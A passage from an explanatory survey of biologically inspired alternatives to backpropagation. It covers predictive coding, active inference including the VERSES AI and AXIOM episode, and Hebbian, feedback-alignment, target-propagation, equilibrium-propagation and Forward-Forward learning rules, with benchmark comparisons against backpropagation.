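Accuracy improved with almost every added layer under backpropagation but fell each time under predictive coding. It fell because the error starts entirely at the output and moves back one layer per settling step, and each step multiplies it by the step size. With a step size of 0.1, the first correction to arrive ten layers back is about ten billion times smaller than the original error. Adding a number that small to an activity near 1 changes nothing in the 32-bit arithmetic that most training uses. A larger step size spreads the error more evenly, but Pinchetti and colleagues found that it made accuracy much worse.

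Other researchers closed most of the ResNet-18 gap within a year. Qi and colleagues reached 92.5% by strengthening the error as it passed back through the network. *Circular Predictive Coding Unlocks Effective Depth* (Salvatori and Forasassi, 2026) uses that figure as a comparison.

In 2025, Innocenti and colleagues focused instead on training deeper networks. They scaled down each layer's contribution according to the network's width and depth, a method borrowed from work on backpropagation, so that activities neither exploded nor vanished. Predictive coding could then reliably train residual networks (networks with skip connections) of up to 128 layers, which reached about 98% accuracy on MNIST and 89% on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale images of clothing. The extra layers were of no use on these tasks, since an ordinary network with three hidden layers, trained with backpropagation,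 had scored 98.3% and 89.5% in Pinchetti and colleagues' tests.

Mohammadi and Ororbia (*Error Highways*, 2026) doubted that most of those layers had learned much. In a 64-layer network trained with the *μPC* recipe, the error took thousands of settling steps to reach the early layers. They argued that the skip connections carried the input almost directly to the end, so the network could classify well while its middle layers barely changed. Their networks had no skip connections, so information had to pass through every layer. They added "highways", fixed random connections that deliver the output error straight to the hidden layers at each settling step. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

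| Data and depth | Standard predictive coding | With error highways | Backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 4 layers | 97.8 | 97.8 | 98.0 |
| MNIST, 16 layers | 35.5 | 96.4 | 97.7 |
| MNIST, 128 layers | 12.8 | 95.8 | 95.0 |
| Fashion-MNIST, 4 layers | 88.1 | 86.3 | 88.6 |
| Fashion-MNIST, 128 layers | 12.4 | 82.1 | 85.6 |

Increasing only the strength of the highways raised accuracy at depth 64 from chance to a plateau, which is good evidence that the highways caused the improvement. The win over backpropagation at 128 layers is less impressive, because backpropagation also does badly at that depth without skip connections, and networks that deep are normally trained with them. The four-layer networks were more accurate than all the 128-layer ones.

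The first strong result on full-size photographs came in June 2026, when Kerjan, Høier and Scellier trained a ten-layer convolutional network on ImageNet (*Training a Predictive Coding Network on ImageNet using Equilibrium Propagation*). They let the network settle twice, once with the output pulled slightly towards the right answer and once with it pushed slightly away, instead of fixing the output to the label. They then changed the weights according to the difference between the two settled states. The right class was missing from the network's top five guesses for 13.2% of the test images, against 12.2% for the same network trained with backpropagation. Its first guess was correct for 66.2%, against 67.7%. That is slightly better than AlexNet in 2012 and better than any capsule network, but far below the roughly 90% of the best current models. Kerjan and colleagues expect deeper networks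 to be more accurate but to take much longer to settle.

### A small language model

This research has rarely used transformers. In their 2026 study of width and depth, Innocenti and colleagues compared the two methods' weight changes in a small transformer trained on Shakespeare one character at a time, but they ran only 100 training steps, partly because settling took so much computation.

Salvatori and Forasassi successfully trained predictive coding networks whose last hidden layer connects back to the first, so activity circulates through a few layers until it settles. Letting the activity settle for longer takes the place of adding layers, so the error never has to pass through many of them. On CIFAR-10, the best version scored 93.5% with 1.5 million parameters, higher than the much larger predictive coding ResNet-18.

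Their language model was a single transformer block in a loop, with 8.7 million parameters. They trained it on 48 million tokens of simple children's stories and, separately, on the same amount of Wikipedia text. They measured perplexity, where a score of 13 means the model is as uncertain about the next token as if it were choosing among 13 equally likely options, so lower is better. The model scored 13.0 on the stories and 110.8 on Wikipedia, compared with 13.3 and 112.6 for the same looped model trained with the exact slopes of the loss.

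This shows that predictive coding can train a transformer on text, but not how the method compares with a normal language model. The baseline had the same unusual loop, and Salvatori and Forasassi did not test a standard stacked transformer. GPT-3 had about 20,000 times as many parameters. Ordinary settling was too slow for the training phase, so they replaced it with a more complex calculation that took 150 iterations per update on the stories and 400 on Wikipedia.

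The same loops solved hard Sudoku puzzles and took longer to settle when the puzzles were harder. A network with 105,000 parameters that repeatedly refined its previous answer solved 85.7% of the test puzzles in one attempt. It solved 99.3% when it tried each puzzle 1,024 times with the digits relabelled and kept its most confident answer. If predictive coding has a distinctive contribution, it may well be spending more time on harder problems, though LLMs already do this by writing longer chains of reasoning.

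### What predictive coding would add

The best argument that predictive coding is more than a slow form of backpropagation comes from Song and colleagues (2024), in *Inferring Neural Activity Before Plasticity as a Foundation for Learning Beyond Backpropagation*. They describe a bear that sees a river and expects to hear water and smell salmon. One day its ears are injured, so it smells the salmon but hears nothing. It ought to lower its expectation of hearing water but still expect to smell salmon.

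Suppose one hidden neuron links the river to both expectations, with every weight and activity equal to 1. Backpropagation lowers the weight into the hidden neuron, and both expectations depend on that weight. After one update with a step size of 0.1, the expected sound drops to 0.81, but the expected smell also drops to 0.90, although it was correct. In predictive coding, the hidden activity first settles at two-thirds. The smell is now stronger than the hidden neuron predicts, so the smell weight goes up, which offsets most of the effect of lowering the shared weight. With a step size that lowers the sound by about the same amount, to 0.80, the smell drops only to 0.96.

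Song and colleagues reported that this reduced interference helped small networks learn from one example at a time and from a series of tasks. Pinchetti and colleagues found that, also on a small scale, the incremental variant had less than half the error of backpropagation when networks compressed and rebuilt photographs of faces.

The first of these advantages, though, comes from the hidden activities moving before the weights do, and in large networks they hardly move. Innocenti and colleagues proved this for networks without the function f. Within the family of weight scalings they considered, the ones that keep a predictive coding network stable as it grows while still letting its hidden layers learn are exactly the ones that work for backpropagation. Under all of them, the divisor that was 5 in the two-weight example approaches 1 as the network gets wider, so the settled energy approaches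 the ordinary loss and the weight changes approach those of backpropagation. The relative difference is proportional to depth divided by width. In a wide enough network, the smell weight in the bear example would get almost no correction. In experiments where the activities had time to settle, ordinary networks, including convolutional networks on ImageNet, matched backpropagation nearly as closely.

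LLMs are much wider than they are deep. GPT-3 has 96 layers, each 12,288 numbers wide. In networks of that shape, stable predictive coding should give roughly the same updates as backpropagation, but with much more computation. The 2026 paper also identified only one regime in which predictive coding had shown a clear speed advantage, networks deeper than they are wide, and found that predictive coding becomes unstable there as the networks grow.

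Experiments by Kerjan and colleagues support the same conclusion. They first chose settings such as the learning rate and batch size for predictive coding and backpropagation together, then tuned only the few specific to predictive coding. Using a different loss or batch size changed accuracy a lot, but switching between the two methods hardly affected it. Much of the recent progress in scaling predictive coding has come from making it behave more like backpropagation.

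Defenders reply that the proof covers only one family of scalings, and Innocenti and colleagues say that others might be stable without turning into backpropagation. Defenders also note that the 128-layer networks of 2025 drifted away from the backpropagation regime during training and still learned. But nobody has yet found a version that stays different from backpropagation and works better at scale. Even the looped networks approximate the exact slopes of an existing kind of looped network.

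The other reply is that different hardware could help. Settling takes a lot of computation because a digital chip has to simulate it. In an analogue circuit, voltages could settle by themselves, and every layer could then update its weights at once. *Predictive Coding Implemented as a Hardware Substrate Computes Gradients faster than Backpropagation* (2026) argues for such an advantage. Salvatori and Forasassi add that a looped circuit of fixed size could run for longer on difficult inputs. But Innocenti and colleagues call it an open question whether predictive coding can run on analogue hardware at all, and Kerjan and colleagues, who work at the chip company Rain AI, say it is unclear whether their own procedure could run there efficiently. If this worked, it would make much the same networks cheaper to train, which could matter a great deal commercially but would not supply an ability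 that today's networks lack.

Predictive coding reached stage 2 with the ImageNet network of June 2026, nine years after Whittington and Bogacz's paper. The largest published language model trained with it still has fewer than 10 million parameters, and no widely used system is trained this way.

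## Active inference

Active inference extends the idea behind predictive coding from perception to action. Karl Friston, a neuroscientist at University College London, derives both theories from what he calls the free energy principle, which says that anything that keeps itself in existence, from a bacterium to a person, must avoid states that are surprising for a thing of its kind. For a fish, being out of water is such a state, and a fish that was often out of water would soon die. Friston holds that the brain avoids surprise by keeping a model of the world and constantly checking it against the senses.

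Surprise here means −ln p(o), the negative logarithm of the probability that the agent's model gives to an observation o. LLMs minimise the same quantity for the next token during training. Unlike an LLM in training, an animal can influence what it observes by moving.

### Variational free energy

An agent usually can't calculate its surprise, because it would have to add up every possible cause of what it sees. It can calculate a substitute, the variational free energy. Write x for the hidden state of the world, p(o, x) for the agent's model of how states and observations go together, and Q(x) for its current belief about the state:

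F = E[ln Q(x) − ln p(o, x)]

The E is an average over the states, weighted by the agent's belief. The formula can be rearranged in two useful ways:

- F = −ln p(o) + KL[Q(x) ‖ p(x|o)]. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one probability distribution is from another and is never negative. F is therefore never smaller than the surprise, and the two are equal when the agent has drawn exactly the right conclusion from the evidence.
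- F = KL[Q(x) ‖ p(x)] − E[ln p(o|x)]. The first term is the cost of moving away from earlier beliefs, and the second rewards explaining the observation well.

If the beliefs are Gaussian, F reduces to a weighted sum of squared errors like the one a predictive coding network minimises.

Perception lowers free energy (F) by changing the belief, while action lowers it by changing the observation. A person who expects to be warm but feels cold can either conclude that the room is cold or light a fire. Friston therefore treats a preference as a kind of expectation.

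### Why the agent explores

To plan ahead, an agent has to score observations that it has not made yet. Active inference gives each plan π an expected free energy, and the agent favours the plans with the lowest scores. Millidge, Tschantz and Buckley (2020), in *Whence the Expected Free Energy?*, write it as follows, where p̃(o) is the distribution of observations the agent would like to have:

G(π) = −E[ln p̃(o)] − E[KL[Q(x|o) ‖ Q(x|π)]]

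The first term is the pragmatic part, which is low when the plan probably leads to preferred outcomes. The second is the epistemic part. It measures how much the agent expects the observation to change its beliefs, and because the formula subtracts it, a plan that teaches the agent more gets a better score. The same total can be written as risk plus ambiguity:

G(π) = KL[Q(o|π) ‖ p̃(o)] + E[H[p(o|x)]]

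Risk is the mismatch between predicted and preferred outcomes. Ambiguity is the uncertainty (entropy, H) about the observation that would remain even if the agent knew the state.

Suppose a robot assigns equal probability to its charging dock being on the left or the right. It can press a button that delivers a small charge half the time, wherever the dock is, or read a sign that points to the dock. Its preferences assign probability 0.4 to the small charge and 0.2 each to no charge, a sign pointing left and a sign pointing right.

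| | Press the button | Read the sign |
|---|---|---|
| Pragmatic term | ½ × 0.92 + ½ × 1.61 = 1.26 | 1.61 |
| Information gained | 0 | ln 2 = 0.69 |
| **Expected free energy** | **1.26** | **0.92** |
| Risk + ambiguity | 0.57 + 0.69 | 0.92 + 0 |

The agent favours reading the sign, although the sign gives it no charge, whereas an agent that cared only about preferred outcomes would press the button. Once it has read the sign, reading it again would teach it nothing, so the sign's score rises to 1.61 and the button becomes the better choice. In reinforcement learning, programmers often get this behaviour by adding a curiosity bonus and choosing its size.

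Active inference needs no added bonus, but its designer still influences the balance by setting the preferences. If the robot's preferences were 0.7 for the small charge and 0.1 for each of the others, the button would score 1.33 and the sign 1.61, so the robot would ignore the sign.

### Where the information term comes from

Supporters often present the expected free energy as the free energy principle applied to the future. They argue that an agent must minimise free energy, and because the future is uncertain, it must choose the plans that it expects to minimise free energy. Millidge, Tschantz and Buckley found a gap in this argument. The ordinary free energy F contains the agent's belief *after* the observation, but the expected free energy G has the belief from *before* the observation in the same place.

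Millidge and colleagues put the later belief back and called the result the free energy of the future. It equals G plus the information gained, so learning now raises the score. In the robot example, this increase cancels the sign's credit of 0.69. The sign scores 1.61 and the button still scores 1.26, so the robot presses the button, which has the lower score. Millidge and colleagues conclude that exploration comes from the way Friston and his colleagues defined G, not from minimising free energy into the future. Reinforcement learning researchers had already added the same information term to other objectives.

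The critics wanted to keep active inference but proposed another objective, the divergence between the future an agent predicts and the one it desires. This objective keeps the exploration and has a clearer origin. They also noted that their conclusions might differ in continuous-time versions of the theory. An objective may work well without a derivation, but defending active inference on that basis gives up the claim that made it special, which was that curiosity follows from a principle governing all living things.

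### The charge that nothing could refute it

Another common objection is that the free energy principle is unfalsifiable. In the best-known puzzle about the principle, a creature that wants to avoid surprise should find a dark, silent room and stay there. Friston answers that people do not expect to spend their lives hungry in the dark, so they would soon find the room very surprising. This answers the puzzle, but the same argument could explain any behaviour, since one can always find expectations that make it unsurprising.

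Friston largely accepts that the free energy principle cannot be tested on its own. He compares it to the principle of stationary action, which physicists use to derive equations of motion but which does not by itself predict where any planet will be. On this view the free energy principle is a modelling framework, and only the models that people build with it can be shown to be wrong. Researchers have built many, including models of human choice, eye movements and psychiatric disorders.

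I think this is a fair defence of the principle as science, but it weakens the principle as an argument about AI.

A framework that can describe every agent, clever or stupid, gives no reason to expect that agents built with it will be clever.

The mathematics of the free energy principle is also disputed. Aguilera, Millidge, Tschantz and Buckley examined whether its equations hold in simple linear systems and found an ambiguity in them. In *Some Minimal Notes on Notation and Minima*, Ramstead and Sakthivadivel (2022) accepted those results as accurate but argued that they do not undermine the principle.

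### The open letter to OpenAI

The strongest claim that active inference leads to general AI came from VERSES AI, which had funded work on predictive coding and had Friston as its chief scientist. On 19 December 2023, it published an open letter to OpenAI's board as a full-page advertisement in The New York Times. In its charter, OpenAI promises to stop competing with, and start assisting, any safety-conscious project that comes close to AGI first. VERSES AI's *The Science and Standards Behind the Breakthrough* cites that clause and describes active inference as a new and "more promising path" to AGI. In the letter, the company claimed "a significant internal breakthrough", according to Wright's *Claiming 'significant breakthrough,' AI company seeks support from OpenAI* (2023). It also put up a billboard outside OpenAI's headquarters that read "Got AGI? Would you like to?", according to DailyAI's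 *VERSES claims AGI breakthrough in open letter to OpenAI* (2023).

The company argued that active inference starts from the best scientific account of intelligence in nature, and that LLMs do not. Its chief executive, Gabriel René, added in *Letter from the CEO* that OpenAI's Sam Altman doubted that LLMs would lead to AGI. Neither point is evidence that active inference would lead to AGI.

### AXIOM

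Better evidence arrived in 2025. Heins, Van de Maele, Tschantz and colleagues (2025), in *AXIOM*, describe an agent that learns simple video games from the pixels on the screen. Tschantz, one of the 2020 critics, was by then at VERSES AI. AXIOM contains no neural network and uses no backpropagation. It has four statistical models, each a collection of clusters:

1. *Objects.* The first model assigns each pixel to a blob according to its colour and position. Each blob is an object with a place, a colour and a size.
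2. *Types.* The second groups objects that look alike, so that a lesson about one falling rock applies to all of them.
3. *Motions.* The third is a shared library of simple movements, such as falling or bouncing.
4. *Interactions.* The fourth learns which movement and which reward tend to follow, given an object's position, its nearest neighbour and the player's action.

A model adds a cluster when no existing cluster explains a new observation well enough. Every 500 frames, AXIOM tries to merge clusters in the fourth model. For example, if it has lost points for missing a ball at several places along the bottom of the screen, merging those events gives it the general rule that missing the ball loses points. To choose a move, AXIOM simulates between 64 and 512 possible futures and compares their expected free energy.

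The researchers wrote ten games for the test, with help from an LLM, and called the set Gameworld 10k. Each agent played each game for 10,000 steps, and the researchers repeated every test ten times. They compared AXIOM with BBF, which learns the value of actions directly, and DreamerV3, which learns a model of the game and practises inside it. Both are among the fastest-learning agents in deep reinforcement learning. The table shows the average total reward, and its last column shows AXIOM without the information term.

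| Game | AXIOM | BBF | DreamerV3 | AXIOM, no information term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aviate | −90 | −90 | −114 | −71 |
| Bounce | 27 | −1 | 14 | 8 |
| Cross | −68 | −48 | −27 | −7 |
| Drive | −49 | −37 | −45 | −32 |
| Explode | 180 | 101 | 35 | 190 |
| Fruits | 182 | 86 | 60 | 200 |
| Gold | 190 | −26 | −21 | 207 |
| Hunt | 206 | 4 | 6 | 216 |
| Impact | 189 | 122 | 168 | 181 |
| Jump | −55 | −96 | −55 | −43 |

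AXIOM beat both opponents in six games, and by a wide margin in Gold and Hunt. It tied with the better opponent in two and had the lowest average in Cross and Drive, although the paper's text says it was better or on par in every game.

The results in the last column are awkward for the theory. Removing the information term, which makes the agent explore, raised the average score in eight of the ten games, though mostly by less than the variation between runs. Heins and colleagues explain that the term sends the agent to informative places where it loses points. They also designed the games not to require difficult exploration, which made them a weak test of the term. Merging clusters mattered much more, and without it AXIOM's score in Hunt fell from 206 to 48.

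AXIOM is also small, with 0.3 to 1.6 million parameters, compared with 6.5 million for BBF and 420 million for DreamerV3. On the same graphics chip, it updated its model in 18 milliseconds per step, while BBF took 135 and DreamerV3 took 221. But AXIOM also spent 252 to 534 milliseconds planning each move, while BBF does not plan. Over 10,000 steps, the total is roughly 22 minutes for BBF, 45 to 92 minutes for AXIOM and almost three hours for DreamerV3.

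VERSES AI's researchers designed the games, adapted the opponents' settings and ran the comparison themselves. The company's *VERSES Digital Brain Featured in WIRED and Popular Mechanics* (2025) says another firm, Soothsayer Analytics, validated the model, and refers readers to a white paper on the VERSES AI website.

### Built-in knowledge as the limit on scale

Gameworld is much easier than the usual tests in reinforcement learning. The Arcade Learning Environment consists of dozens of Atari games, many with detailed graphics and rewards that come long after the moves that earned them. MuJoCo simulates robot bodies with realistic physics. Heins and colleagues deliberately left out these difficulties to isolate fast learning. Their games show single-coloured shapes that move along smooth paths and occasionally touch, which matches almost exactly the assumptions built into AXIOM. BBF and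 DreamerV3 have to learn from scratch that there are objects. With more than 10,000 steps, they improve on the games they failed.

The experiment shows that an agent with the right assumptions learns much faster than one without them. This matters because people also seem to start life with some expectations about objects. But the experiment does not show that active inference caused the advantage. An agent with the same four models and an ordinary reward objective might do as well, and the last column of the table suggests that it would.

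Earlier active inference agents depended on human knowledge even more. A researcher would typically list the possible states of one task and write out how each action changes them. This quickly becomes unmanageable, because a world with ten features that each take ten values has ten billion states. The number of possible plans also grows quickly, and five possible actions give almost ten million sequences of ten moves. AXIOM partly solves both problems, because it learns how many objects, types and motions it needs and samples only a few hundred futures. Heins and colleagues still chose what an object is, and they name these engineered assumptions as the main limitation. They hope future versions will learn these assumptions from data and move on to Atari and Minecraft.

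Several researchers have instead let a neural network learn the states, and their agents have solved some reinforcement learning benchmarks. Such an agent is hard to tell apart from other agents that plan with a learned world model and have a curiosity bonus, so its success would be weak evidence for Friston's principle in particular.

### The end of AI research at VERSES AI

VERSES AI marketed AXIOM as a "digital brain" and planned to sell it for use in ordinary devices. VERSES AI (2026) announced that René and his co-founder Dan Mapes had resigned in February 2026 for personal reasons. In April, the software company Prodigii agreed to pay $350,000 up front and at least $125,000 a quarter for a licence that included AXIOM, according to VERSES AI's *Prodigii Licenses VERSES® Technology* (2026).

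The deal lasted less than two months. On 18 June VERSES AI said it was ending the agreement and all its AI research, and gave limited capital as one reason. Friston resigned, along with the chief operating officer and the chief technology officer. By the end of the month the finance chief and the interim chief executive had resigned too. In July the company warned that it might not find a deal that would let it continue operating.

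VERSES AI's collapse is weak evidence about whether active inference works, because a company can run out of money while its science is sound. But it leaves the 2023 claim without a sponsor. The company never showed publicly that it was close to AGI, and investors were willing to fund unconventional AI, since they backed LeCun's and Silver's companies.

Active inference has barely reached stage 1. Its agents have learned small games and control tasks, but no widely used system chooses its actions by minimising expected free energy.

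## Hebbian and other local learning rules

Hebbian learning is older than predictive coding and active inference, and it starts from a single connection rather than a theory of what the whole brain does. In *The Organization of Behavior* (1949), the psychologist Donald Hebb proposed that when one neuron repeatedly helps to make another fire, the connection between them grows stronger. A synapse could do this alone, because the activity of both neurons is available where they meet. More than 75 years later, nobody has shown that a large network can learn hard tasks from such local changes. Researchers have tried many ways of adding what Hebb's rule lacks, and the methods that scale best are mostly those that restore the most of backpropagation's error signal.

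### Hebb's rule and Oja's correction

In an artificial network, Hebb's rule changes a weight by Δw = η × x × y, where x is the activity of the sending neuron, y is the activity of the receiving neuron, and η is the step size. Used alone, the rule can make weights grow without limit. For example, a neuron with one input, x = 1, and a weight of 0.5 has an output of y = 0.5. With η = 0.1, the rule adds 0.05 to the weight. The larger weight produces a larger output, which leads to a larger increase at the next step. The weight therefore grows by 10% at every step, reaching 1.3 after 10 steps and almost 6,900 after 100.

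In 1982 the Finnish computer scientist Erkki Oja added a term that makes the weight decay when the output is large:

Δw = η × y × (x − y × w)

At a weight of 0.5, this adds 0.0375. At a weight of 1 it adds nothing, and at a weight of 2 it subtracts 0.6, so the weight settles at 1. A neuron with many inputs ends up with weights whose squares add up to 1, and it responds most strongly to the combination of inputs that varies most. Researchers usually add competition, so that only the most active neurons in a layer change much, because otherwise they would all learn the same pattern.

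### What Hebb's rule cannot do alone

Hebbian neurons learn common patterns without labels, but the patterns they learn may not be useful. In the two-weight network used earlier, the input is 2, the hidden neuron outputs 1 and the network outputs 2. The weight w₁ should rise if the desired output is 3 and fall if it is 1. Hebb's rule raises it by the same amount in both cases, because its formula does not include the desired output. The missing step is credit assignment, which is working out how much each hidden connection contributed to the error at the output.

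The lack of credit assignment matters more on harder tasks. *Hebbian Learning with Global Direction* (Hua, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compared backpropagation with SoftHebb, a leading Hebbian method that uses competition, on the same small convolutional network. SoftHebb's accuracy was 6.6 percentage points lower on CIFAR-10, 7.6 points lower on CIFAR-100 (the same kind of picture in 100 classes) and 32.8 points lower on ImageNet, where it scored 26%.

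In the brain, chemicals such as dopamine can strengthen, block or even reverse a synapse's change, so many researchers add one to Hebb's rule as a "third factor". Hua and colleagues imitated this by using Oja's rule with competition to set the size of each weight change and another signal to set its direction. A 50-layer ResNet trained this way scored 73.1% on ImageNet, against 76.0% with backpropagation. But the direction signal came from backpropagation, separately for each weight, and no known chemical carries anything so precise. The Hebbian part did contribute something, since accuracy in a 20-layer network on CIFAR-10 dropped from 86.7% to 63.2% when every change had the same size, although that comparison left out momentum and other aids that such methods normally use.

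### Feedback alignment

Timothy Lillicrap and colleagues found in 2016 that the backward weights need not match the forward ones. Their method, feedback alignment, has three steps:

1. Run the network forward and compute the error at the output, as usual.
2. Send the error back through fixed random weights in place of copies of the forward weights.
3. Change each weight in proportion to the error that arrives at its receiving neuron, times the activity of its sending neuron.

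Feedback alignment can train a network because the forward weights adapt to the random feedback. In the two-weight network, backpropagation multiplies the output error of −1 by w₂ = 2. Suppose feedback alignment instead multiplies it by a random weight of −0.5. The hidden neuron's share of the error now has the wrong sign, so w₁ falls and the output at first gets worse. Once w₁ is negative, the hidden activity is negative too, and the output error starts pushing w₂ down. Eventually w₂ turns negative, like the random weight, and from then on the feedback has the right sign. With small steps, training ends near w₁ = −1.76 and w₂ = −0.85, and the network outputs 3. Refinetti, d'Ascoli and colleagues (2020), in *Align, then memorise*, found that larger shallow networks also align with the feedback before they fit the data.

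Direct feedback alignment, which Arild Nøkland also proposed in 2016, skips the layer-by-layer journey. Every hidden layer l has its own fixed random matrix Bₗ, which turns the output error δ into that layer's error:

δₗ = (Bₗδ) ⊙ f′(aₗ)

Here aₗ holds the sums that the neurons compute, f′ is the slope of each neuron's function at that sum, and ⊙ multiplies the two lists entry by entry. No layer has to wait for the one above it. Lin, Fan and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Nonlinear Direct Feedback Alignment for Scalable Backpropagation-Free Training* that if all the layers ran in parallel, the backward computation for a 32-layer ResNet would take 0.24 milliseconds, compared with 3.45 for backpropagation.

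In *Direct Feedback Alignment Scales to Modern Deep Learning Tasks and Architectures*, Launay, Poli and colleagues (2020) came close to matching backpropagation on recommender systems and on generating new views of a scene. The gap was larger for transformers, which they attributed to design practices developed around backpropagation. *Scaling Laws Beyond Backpropagation* (2022) tested language models with 60 million to 500 million parameters and found no size at which the saved computation made up for the worse predictions.

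Neither version is local in Hebb's sense, because every layer has to receive a whole list of errors, but both remove the need for matching forward and backward weights. A later method, Weight Mirror (2019), learns backward weights that line up with the forward ones and comes within half a point of backpropagation on ImageNet, according to *The Forward-Backward Disconnect*, a survey of learning rules by Al Mubasher and Awad (2026). This weakens the objection that backpropagation in the brain would require symmetric weights, but Weight Mirror still needs a separate error signal travelling backwards.

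### Target propagation

Target propagation, an idea that LeCun explored in 1986, sends desired activities backwards where backpropagation sends errors. Bartunov, Santoro and colleagues (2018), in *Assessing the Scalability of Biologically-Motivated Deep Learning Algorithms and Architectures*, describe the modern form:

1. Run the network forward.
2. Set the target for the output layer to the correct answer.
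3. Work downwards. At each layer, a learned inverse g takes the target of the layer above and computes what this layer's activity should have been.
4. Change each layer's weights to bring its activity closer to its target.
5. Train each inverse to reconstruct a layer's activity from the layer above.

In the two-weight network, the perfect inverse of w₂ halves its input, so a target of 3 at the output becomes a target of 1.5 for the hidden neuron. A learned inverse is never perfect, and one that multiplied by 0.6 would give a target of 1.8. Difference target propagation reduces this error by setting the target to h − g(y) + g(3), which is 1 − 1.2 + 1.8 = 1.6.

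Every picture of a dog has the same correct output, so simple target propagation would give the layer just below the output the same target for every dog. The original difference method avoided this by using a gradient from backpropagation for that one layer. When Bartunov and colleagues removed the gradient, accuracy on CIFAR-10 dropped markedly, and adding an extra output that carried more information about the image recovered only part of the lost accuracy.

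### Equilibrium propagation

Benjamin Scellier and Yoshua Bengio introduced this method in *Equilibrium Propagation* (2016). It applies to networks that settle, meaning that connected neurons influence each other in both directions until the whole system reaches a state of low energy, as a ball comes to rest in a bowl. The usual version trains in four steps:

1. Fix the input and let the network settle.
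2. Pull the output slightly towards the correct answer, with strength β, and let it settle again.
3. Push the output slightly away from the correct answer, with the same strength, and let it settle a third time.
4. Change each weight according to the difference between the two nudged states.

In the simplest such network, the change to a weight is proportional to (p₊ − p₋)/2β, where p₊ and p₋ are the products of the activities at the weight's two ends after the pull and after the push. If the product is 0.52 after the pull and 0.48 after the push, and β is 0.1, the result is 0.2 and the weight rises. This is Hebb's rule applied after the pull minus Hebb's rule applied after the push. As β shrinks, the changes approach those of gradient descent, so the method assigns credit, and it does so through the network's ordinary activity.

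Settling takes so much computation that equilibrium propagation was limited to small images for years, and its best score on ImageNet shrunk to 32 by 32 pixels was 46%. E P and Srinivasan (2025), in *Scaling Equilibrium Propagation to Deeper Neural Network Architectures*, reached 93.9% on CIFAR-10 with 13 layers, about the same as backpropagation. Kerjan and colleagues (2026) got their full ImageNet result by using equilibrium propagation on a predictive coding network, which takes less computation because it needs no settling in step 1. *PotentialEP* (2026) uses equilibrium propagation to train models that generate CIFAR-sized images.

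### Forward-Forward

Hinton's Forward-Forward algorithm, from December 2022, drops the backward pass and gives every layer its own objective. The network runs forward twice, once on positive data and once on negative data. According to *Graph Neural Networks Go Forward-Forward* (2023), Hinton wrote a label into an unused corner of each image. An image with its correct label is positive, and one with a wrong label is negative. Each layer then learns to have high "goodness" on positive data and low goodness on negative data. Goodness G is the sum of the squared activities in the layer. With a threshold θ and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), the layer's loss is:

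−ln σ(G₊ − θ) − ln σ(θ − G₋)

Suppose a layer has two neurons and θ is 3. On a positive image their activities are 1 and 2, so G₊ = 5 and the layer assigns a probability of σ(2) = 0.88 that the image is positive. On a negative image both activities are 1, so G₋ = 2 and the probability is σ(−1) = 0.27. The resulting weight changes are proportional to:

- 0.12 × x × y on the positive image, because the layer was 0.12 short of certainty
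- −0.27 × x × y on the negative image

Both updates multiply Hebb's product by a factor that the whole layer shares. The layer then rescales its activity to a standard length before passing it on. Without this rescaling, the next layer could separate positive from negative images by the length of the activity alone and would learn nothing new. To classify an image, the network tries every label and picks the one with the highest goodness.

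Hinton's MNIST network matched backpropagation's error of about 1.4% but needed roughly three times as many passes through the data. Later versions use more elaborate measures of goodness. Gong, Staszewski and Xu were the first to train a network this way on ImageNet, in *Adaptive Spatial Goodness Encoding* (2025). *Covariance-Aware Goodness for Scalable Forward-Forward Learning* (2026) reports the strongest result on ImageNet-100, a subset with 100 classes.

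### The measured gap

The table gives top-1 accuracy (the percentage of first guesses that are right) next to the accuracy of backpropagation on the same network.

| Method | Network | Dataset | Accuracy | Backpropagation | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target propagation, best variant | 7 locally connected layers | ImageNet | 1.7 | 28.6 | Bartunov and colleagues |
| Feedback alignment | 7 locally connected layers | ImageNet | 6.9 | 28.6 | Bartunov and colleagues |
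| Hebbian with competition (SoftHebb) | 3 convolutional layers | ImageNet | 26.1 | 58.8 | Hua and colleagues |
| Forward-Forward | ResNet-18, four times as wide | ImageNet | 51.6 | 69.6 at normal width | Gong and colleagues |
| Forward-Forward | VGG-16 | ImageNet-100 | 73.0 | – | *Covariance-Aware Goodness* |
| Direct feedback alignment, 3 modules | ResNet-32 | ImageNet | 44.2 | 69.2 | Lin and colleagues |
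| Direct feedback alignment, 3 modules | Small vision transformer | ImageNet | 0.7 | 73.6 | Lin and colleagues |
| The same with learned nonlinear feedback | Small vision transformer | ImageNet | 66.3 | 73.6 | Lin and colleagues |
| Equilibrium propagation | 13-layer ResNet | CIFAR-10 | 93.9 | about the same | E P and Srinivasan |
| Equilibrium propagation | 10-layer predictive coding network | ImageNet | 66.2 | 67.7 | Kerjan and colleagues |
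| Hebbian size, direction from backpropagation | ResNet-50 | ImageNet | 73.1 | 76.0 | Hua and colleagues |
| Weight Mirror | ResNet-50 | ImageNet | 76.6 | 77.1 | Al Mubasher and Awad |

The 2018 scores, including backpropagation's, were low partly because Bartunov and colleagues chose not to let their networks reuse weights across the image, which convolutional networks do but real neurons probably can't. They also thought it premature to conclude that target propagation cannot work on ImageNet, since other researchers had spent years tuning network designs for backpropagation.

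Lin and colleagues' results make direct feedback alignment look slightly better than it is, because they split each ImageNet network into three modules and used ordinary backpropagation inside each one. Their own method replaces the fixed random matrix with a small trained network that predicts the label from a layer's activity, and it computes the feedback from that network's gradients.

The methods in the table that come within a few points of backpropagation all closely estimate its gradients or use part of them. Al Mubasher and Awad call a rule "strictly local" only if it sends no error signal of any kind back through the network, and they found no such rule that matched backpropagation on full ImageNet or on a GPT-class language model.

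Language is an even harder test. *Backpropagation-Free Trunk Training via the Split Forward Gradients* (2026) describes a GPT-style model that learns most of its weights from a few numbers per step, each measuring how the loss changes along a random direction. Its perplexity on Wikipedia text was 386.7, compared with 149.6 for the same model trained with backpropagation and 75.5 for a better-tuned backpropagation run. It used about a third less memory, but each step took 3.2 times as long.

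### Why depth and difficulty widen the gap

A fixed random matrix carries the error back to a layer in the same way for every image. The right feedback path differs from image to image because it depends on which neurons in the layers above are active, and an inactive neuron should pass nothing back. With more layers above, more neurons can change the path, so the fixed matrix becomes a worse substitute. Lin and colleagues saw this effect on CIFAR-10, where direct feedback alignment scored 72.7% with a ResNet-32 divided into four modules and 60.6% with 16, while backpropagation scored 92.2%.

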